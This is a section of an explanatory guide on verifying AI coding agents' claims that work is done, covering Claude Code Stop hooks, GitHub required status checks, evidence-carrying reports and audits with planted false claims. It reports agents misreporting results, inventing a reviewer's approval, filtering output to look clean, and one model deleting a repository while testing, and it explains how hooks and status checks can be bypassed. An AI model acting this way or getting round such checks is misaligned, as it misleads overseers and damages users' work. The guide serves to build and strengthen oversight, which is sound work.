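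| "The bug is fixed." | A new test that passes | Run the new test on the old code and see whether it fails with the reported symptom. |
| "A double click produces one charge." | One charge on a fast connection | Click twice on a slow connection and count the charges. |
| "Every table gets its indexes." | Two passing tests that compare indexes | Start with a table that has a composite key and no indexes, then list its indexes afterwards. |
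| "Sessions from the main branch no longer appear." | A filter in the diff and passing tests | Save a checkpoint in the latest commit and look for a session known to be on the main branch. |
| "The flush command works." | A flush at some point during the test | Clear the record, call the command and look for a new flush. |
| "The library is complete." | A demonstration page that passes every test | Disable the library's code and see whether the tests fail. |
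| "The database supports joins, grouping and filters." | Passing tests for each feature | Run one query that needs all three. |
| "The vulnerability is fixed." | The known input no longer crashes the program | Try similar inputs that the program is supposed to accept. |
| "This is ready to merge." | Passing hidden tests | Have a maintainer read the changes. |

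## Making acceptance depend on a check

A busy reviewer who knows how to check a claim may still merge the work without checking it. A team can ask for a check, for example in the agent's instructions or the review guidelines. It can also set up its tools so that nobody can accept the work until the check passes.

Asking agents to check their work is only partly effective. After one kind of reminder that Zhang and colleagues tested, agents ran some command within two turns 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but ran a recognisable check only 58% to 72% of the time. The study's completion gates also only asked for a check, because each accepted the agent's second attempt to finish whether or not it had checked anything.

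If work can still be accepted when nobody has run the check, the check is a request rather than a requirement.

### A completion hook in a coding tool

In Claude Code, a hook is typically a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in the session. A Stop hook runs each time the main agent finishes responding. For the invented online shop, it could run this script:

```
#!/bin/bash
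if ! pytest tests/checkout > /tmp/checkout.log 2>&1; then
  echo "The checkout tests fail. Read /tmp/checkout.log." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

According to Anthropic's documentation, the hook works as follows:

1. The agent writes its final message and stops calling tools.
2. Claude Code runs the script and passes it details of the session, including the text of that message.
3. If the script returns exit code 0, the agent's turn ends.
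4. If the script returns 2, Claude Code sends its error message to the agent as the reason to continue, and the agent goes back to work.
5. The hook runs again when the agent next tries to finish. If it has sent the agent back eight times in a row without the agent calling a tool, Claude Code ends the turn anyway.

Exit code 1, the usual code for failure, doesn't block the agent from finishing. Pytest returns 1 when tests fail, so a hook that passed on pytest's exit code would let the agent finish with failing tests. Claude Code also ignores exit code 2 if the script printed nothing to standard output and its error message says a file is missing. A script that forwards a test's missing-file error could therefore fail to block the agent even when the test has found a real fault. The script above avoids this by sending the test output to a log.

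A Stop hook that crashes, times out or cannot start doesn't block either. Users can set many other hooks to block when they fail, but that setting has no effect on a Stop hook because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. The hook also doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn.

Anyone who can edit the settings file that defines the hook can delete the hook. Users can also turn off all their hooks with one setting, or for a single run from the command line. An administrator can prevent this by putting the hook in the organisation's managed settings, which users' own settings cannot override. An agent with permission to edit the project may still be able to change the hook's script or the tests the script runs, so both need protection.

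A model can decide in place of a script. Claude Code's `/goal` command keeps the agent working until a model decides that a stated condition holds. That model doesn't run commands or read files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. The check therefore depends on what the agent displays, and filtered output like the line behind "All clean" might satisfy it. Another type of hook starts a subagent that can read files before it decides, but Anthropic calls it experimental and recommends command hooks for production work.

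Even a reliable Stop hook controls only when the agent's turn ends. Anyone with the right permissions can still merge the code.

### A required status check on a code host

A status check is a result, such as success or failure, that a person or system attaches to a commit. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how a repository's administrators can make such results a condition for merging:

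1. An administrator creates a protection rule for the main branch and names the checks it requires.
2. The agent pushes a commit to its own branch and opens a pull request.
3. The continuous integration system runs the tests on that commit and sends the result to GitHub.
4. GitHub blocks the merge until every required check has reported an acceptable result.
5. If the rule is strict, the agent's branch must also include the latest changes from the main branch.

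GitHub accepts a required check marked "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful", so a commit can pass the check without being tested. GitHub would also have received an ordinary success from the run that skipped the double-click test, because the rest of that run passed. A team can prevent both problems by adding a final step that always runs, counts the tests and fails if an essential one did not run.

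By default, any person or program with permission to write to the repository can set the result of any check, so an agent with that permission could mark its own work as passing. Administrators can prevent this by naming one app as the only accepted source of the result. They are exempt from this rule unless they turn on the setting that applies it to them.

| | Stop hook in Claude Code | Required status check on GitHub |
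|---|---|---|
| What it can block | The end of the agent's turn | A merge into the protected branch |
| What it usually tests | The agent's working folder | The pushed commit |
| If the check never reports | The turn ends | The merge stays blocked |
| Who can get around it | Anyone who can edit the settings, unless an administrator manages the hook | Administrators, unless the rule also applies to them |

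The hook and the status check work well together because the hook catches faults while the agent can still fix them easily, and the status check controls what can enter the project.

### Who may record what

These controls fail if the agent can write the results they depend on. Each entry in the acceptance record should come from whoever is responsible for it.

| Entry | Who records it | How to enforce it |
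|---|---|---|
| "Ready for review" | The agent | Let the agent push only to its own branches. |
| Test result | The system that ran the tests | Accept the result only from that system's app. |
| Approval | The reviewer, from their own account | Require an approving review before the merge. |
| Task complete | The code host or task tracker | Change the status only after the test result and approval have arrived. |

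Claude Code can apply the same rule to an agent's task list. When an agent tries to mark an item complete, a hook can run the tests and leave the item open if they fail.

The agent needs its own account for this to work. If it uses a developer's login, GitHub cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. GitHub can also require the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. If the agent pushed from the developer's account, the developer's approval would not meet that rule, even if they had reviewed the work properly.

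An agent may also be able to edit the tests or the file that configures what the continuous integration system runs. A team can assign these files to a code owner, and GitHub then requires the owner's approval for any change to them. The team should also restrict who can dismiss a review that requests changes, because by default anyone with write permission can dismiss one if the reviewer is unavailable.

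Suppose the agent's report on the double-click fix ends with "Reviewed and approved by Priya." This is another completion claim and shouldn't count as an approval, because Priya may have approved an earlier version, only the plan, or nothing. An agent can invent a person's consent, like the one that made up sixteen answers and filed them as settled decisions. The reviewer should look for an approval from Priya's own account on the pull request and check which commit it covers.

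The same applies when the reviewer is a model. If a coordinating agent reports that "the critic found no problems", the harness should take both the verdict and the version the critic examined from the critic's own output.

### Reviewing the second submission

In the single-round critic designs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the critic either approved the work or returned its objections. If it objected, the agent revised the work, and the harness accepted the next submission without another review. The four-critic panel did not review revisions either. These unreviewed revisions are probably riskier than the work critics approved, because a critic had suspected a fault in each earlier version.

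In the date-pattern task, the agent's first repair after the critic's objection did not fix the fault, and the harness would have accepted the pattern if the agent had stopped there.

The instructions for later rounds in the same study are a good model for any reviewer. The critic first rebuilt its list of requirements from the task and looked for any it had missed. It then repeated each failed check on the new version, having been warned that the agent's claim to have fixed a problem is not evidence. Finally, it rechecked the most important requirements that had passed, in case the repair had broken them.

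Allowing a second round raised the average cost per attempt by 14 cents, or about 30%, which comes to roughly $4.80 for each additional attempt solved. The average includes attempts that the critic approved in the first round, so a second round costs more than 14 cents when it happens. Most of the money goes to the coding agent's further work. Even with up to four rounds, the critic accounted for less than a fifth of the total cost.

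If the harness accepts whatever follows the reviewer's last objection, the accepted version has not been reviewed, and adding rounds doesn't change that. A team that wants every accepted version reviewed has to treat the last objection as a rejection and pass the work to a person. It also has to limit the number of rounds, because more rounds don't always help and repeated repairs can damage working code.

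On GitHub, the equivalent risk is an approval that stays valid after the agent pushes more commits. A team can have GitHub dismiss approvals when the diff changes, so someone has to approve the work again. A milder alternative is to require approval of only the latest push, by someone other than the person or agent that made it. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams worried about unapproved content entering an approved pull request.

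### A report that carries its evidence

Agents can make all these checks easier by reporting what they tested. The agent that rebuilt the hanging plugin told the user that the plugin "should start normally" but did not say that it had tested it for 19 milliseconds with a mock client.

The word "should" expressed some doubt, but the user couldn't tell from it what the agent had left untested. Yang and colleagues propose a faithful version, which adds that start-up in OpenCode, the real host program, still has to be checked.

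They recommend that a completion claim name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. Adding the exact command lets the reviewer repeat the check. For the agent's first attempt at the double-click fix, the report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The change breaks none of the existing checkout tests. |
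| Version | Commit `7c41e9b` |
| Command | `pytest tests/checkout -rs` |
| Conditions | Payment simulator off |
| Result | 41 passed, 1 skipped, exit code 0 |
| Not checked | A double click on a slow connection, which the skipped test covers |

The agent based its original claim that the bug was fixed on the same run, but a reviewer who reads the table can see that nobody has tested the customer's complaint. The harness should fill in the version, command and result from the run record where it can, because an agent can misreport those as easily as anything else.

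The format would also help an agent that takes over the work. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping established results separate from pending checks in progress records. In the July compaction case, an entry for the interrupted script would have included exit code 143, which would have given the new session a reason to open the output file. A correction should also name the claim it replaces, keep the parts that were right and state what would confirm the repair. When one user reported that a fix still failed on a fresh build with a particular checkpoint, a useful reply would have named that checkpoint as the next thing to test.

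Nobody has tested whether this format improves reviewers' decisions, and it might make some worse. In the experiment by Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, people followed an AI reviewer's recommendation more often when it came with reasons, so a neat table of evidence may persuade people who don't verify any of it. Agents could also avoid making false claims by listing almost everything as unchecked. Yang and colleagues propose comparing overstated, faithful and over-cautious reports on identical work, which would test for both problems.

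### How much to check

Based on a rough calculation from the Yang study, unfaithful claims might require an average of about 4.7 minutes of follow-up per report. This is the share of reports with an unfaithful claim (0.3724) multiplied by the average recorded follow-up (12.71 minutes).

The figure of 4.7 minutes per report is too rough to use as a limit on how long a reviewer should spend. The 12.71 minutes cover recorded agent time, including any waits, but not the developer's own work between messages. The calculation also combines two separate samples and assumes that somebody challenges every report with an unfaithful claim, though many of those claims are probably too minor for anyone to pursue.

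The 12.71-minute figure also excludes harm from undetected failures, because a user had caught every case it is based on. Charging a customer twice or leaving a security hole open for a month could be far worse than losing a few minutes of an agent's time.

A better rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. The expected saving is the chance that the claim is false, times the chance that the check would reveal this, times the loss from accepting it. The numbers in these two examples are invented:

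- **"The fix is live in production."** The claim is false 5% of the time, and accepting a false one costs eight hours. Comparing the running version with the commit takes two minutes and catches nine errors in ten. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 480, or 21.6 minutes.
- **"There are now 14 pending items."** The claim is false 20% of the time, but a false one costs only five minutes. Even a perfect check saves just one minute on average, so it isn't worth spending two minutes on.

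The less reliable claim needs less checking here because little depends on it. Teams rarely know these probabilities, but they can usually tell which errors would be hard or impossible to undo.

Deployment and security claims also deserve more scrutiny because people who accept them skip their own checks. Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer may omit a security check or rely on a fix that is missing from the running version. They recommend confirming that the evidence covers the right environment and version, and leaving the final decision on deployment and security to the responsible person. A fixed rule is safer for these claims than estimating the risk each time, because a reviewer in a hurry will tend to judge it low.

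### What enforced checks cost

Any required check will sometimes block good work. If a project has ten required checks and each fails by chance on 2% of correct commits, at least one will fail on about 18% of correct commits. Developers who often see this will rerun the checks until they pass, or ask an administrator to bypass them. A model critic can block even more good work, since model reviewers rejected much more correct code when they had to explain and repair what they rejected. A team that requires a critic therefore needs a way to appeal its rejections to a person, and should count how often appeals succeed.

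Checks also cause delays. A Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding, even if it has only stopped to ask a question, so a twenty-minute test suite in the hook would be a nuisance. It makes more sense to run a short set of tests there and the full suite before the merge. Under a strict rule on GitHub, each merge can force other open branches to update and rerun their tests. A merge queue avoids some of this work by automatically testing each change with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it.

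Some checks also damage the work they are meant to test. At the start of one run, Zhang and colleagues instructed Qwen3.7-Max to test its work, a server that published files from a repository. The model deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that did the publishing. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task, which it had passed in a run without the instructions. Running required checks on a copy prevents this kind of damage.

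The most serious problem is a check that passes without testing anything relevant. If a gate requires only evidence of testing, almost any successful command will satisfy it. In another run, a reminder led DeepSeek V4-Flash to confirm that its rewritten database query returned the right results, but the query was too slow to meet the task's speed requirement. The model could have truthfully reported that it had tested its change, and a gate that required only that would have accepted the query.

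The reviewer should therefore decide which command and result the task requires before the agent starts, and the gate should specify both. For a bug fix, the gate can also require a new test that fails on the old code with the reported symptom. Someone still has to review the gate periodically, since a check that never fails may no longer be testing anything.

### Planting false claims to test the reviewers

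A gate can require a reviewer's approval, but it can't detect whether the reviewer checked anything first. A team can test this by occasionally putting a false claim into a work report and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

| Planted claim | What a reviewer must do to catch it |
|---|---|
| "All 42 tests pass," when one was skipped | Count the tests in the output. |
| "The new test fails on the old code," when it passes there | Run the test on the old code. |
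| "The fix is running on the test server," when an older commit is | Compare the version on the server with the commit. |
| "Priya approved this version," when she approved an earlier one | Look up the approval and its commit. |

The auditor should choose sound work and plant a false claim only in the report, so that an accidental merge does no harm. They should record the correct answer in advance and restore the report afterwards, because a later agent may otherwise rely on the planted claim. Reviewers should know that audits take place, but not when. A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the false claim, since someone who sends the work back over its style has not checked the claim.

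A handful of planted false claims can show that reviewers aren't checking. Reviewers who catch four false claims in five would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so five misses are strong evidence that they catch far fewer. Five catches are less informative, because a team that catches only 55% of false claims would still catch all five about one time in twenty. If a team catches twenty out of twenty, its catch rate is probably above 86%, at least for the kinds of claim in the audit.

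The audit may also change how carefully people review. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more hidden defects just after seeing a visible failure, and reviewers may likewise be more careful for a while after catching a planted claim. Spreading the planted claims over several months gives a better picture of ordinary reviews. With a model critic, the team can run many planted claims at once and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.
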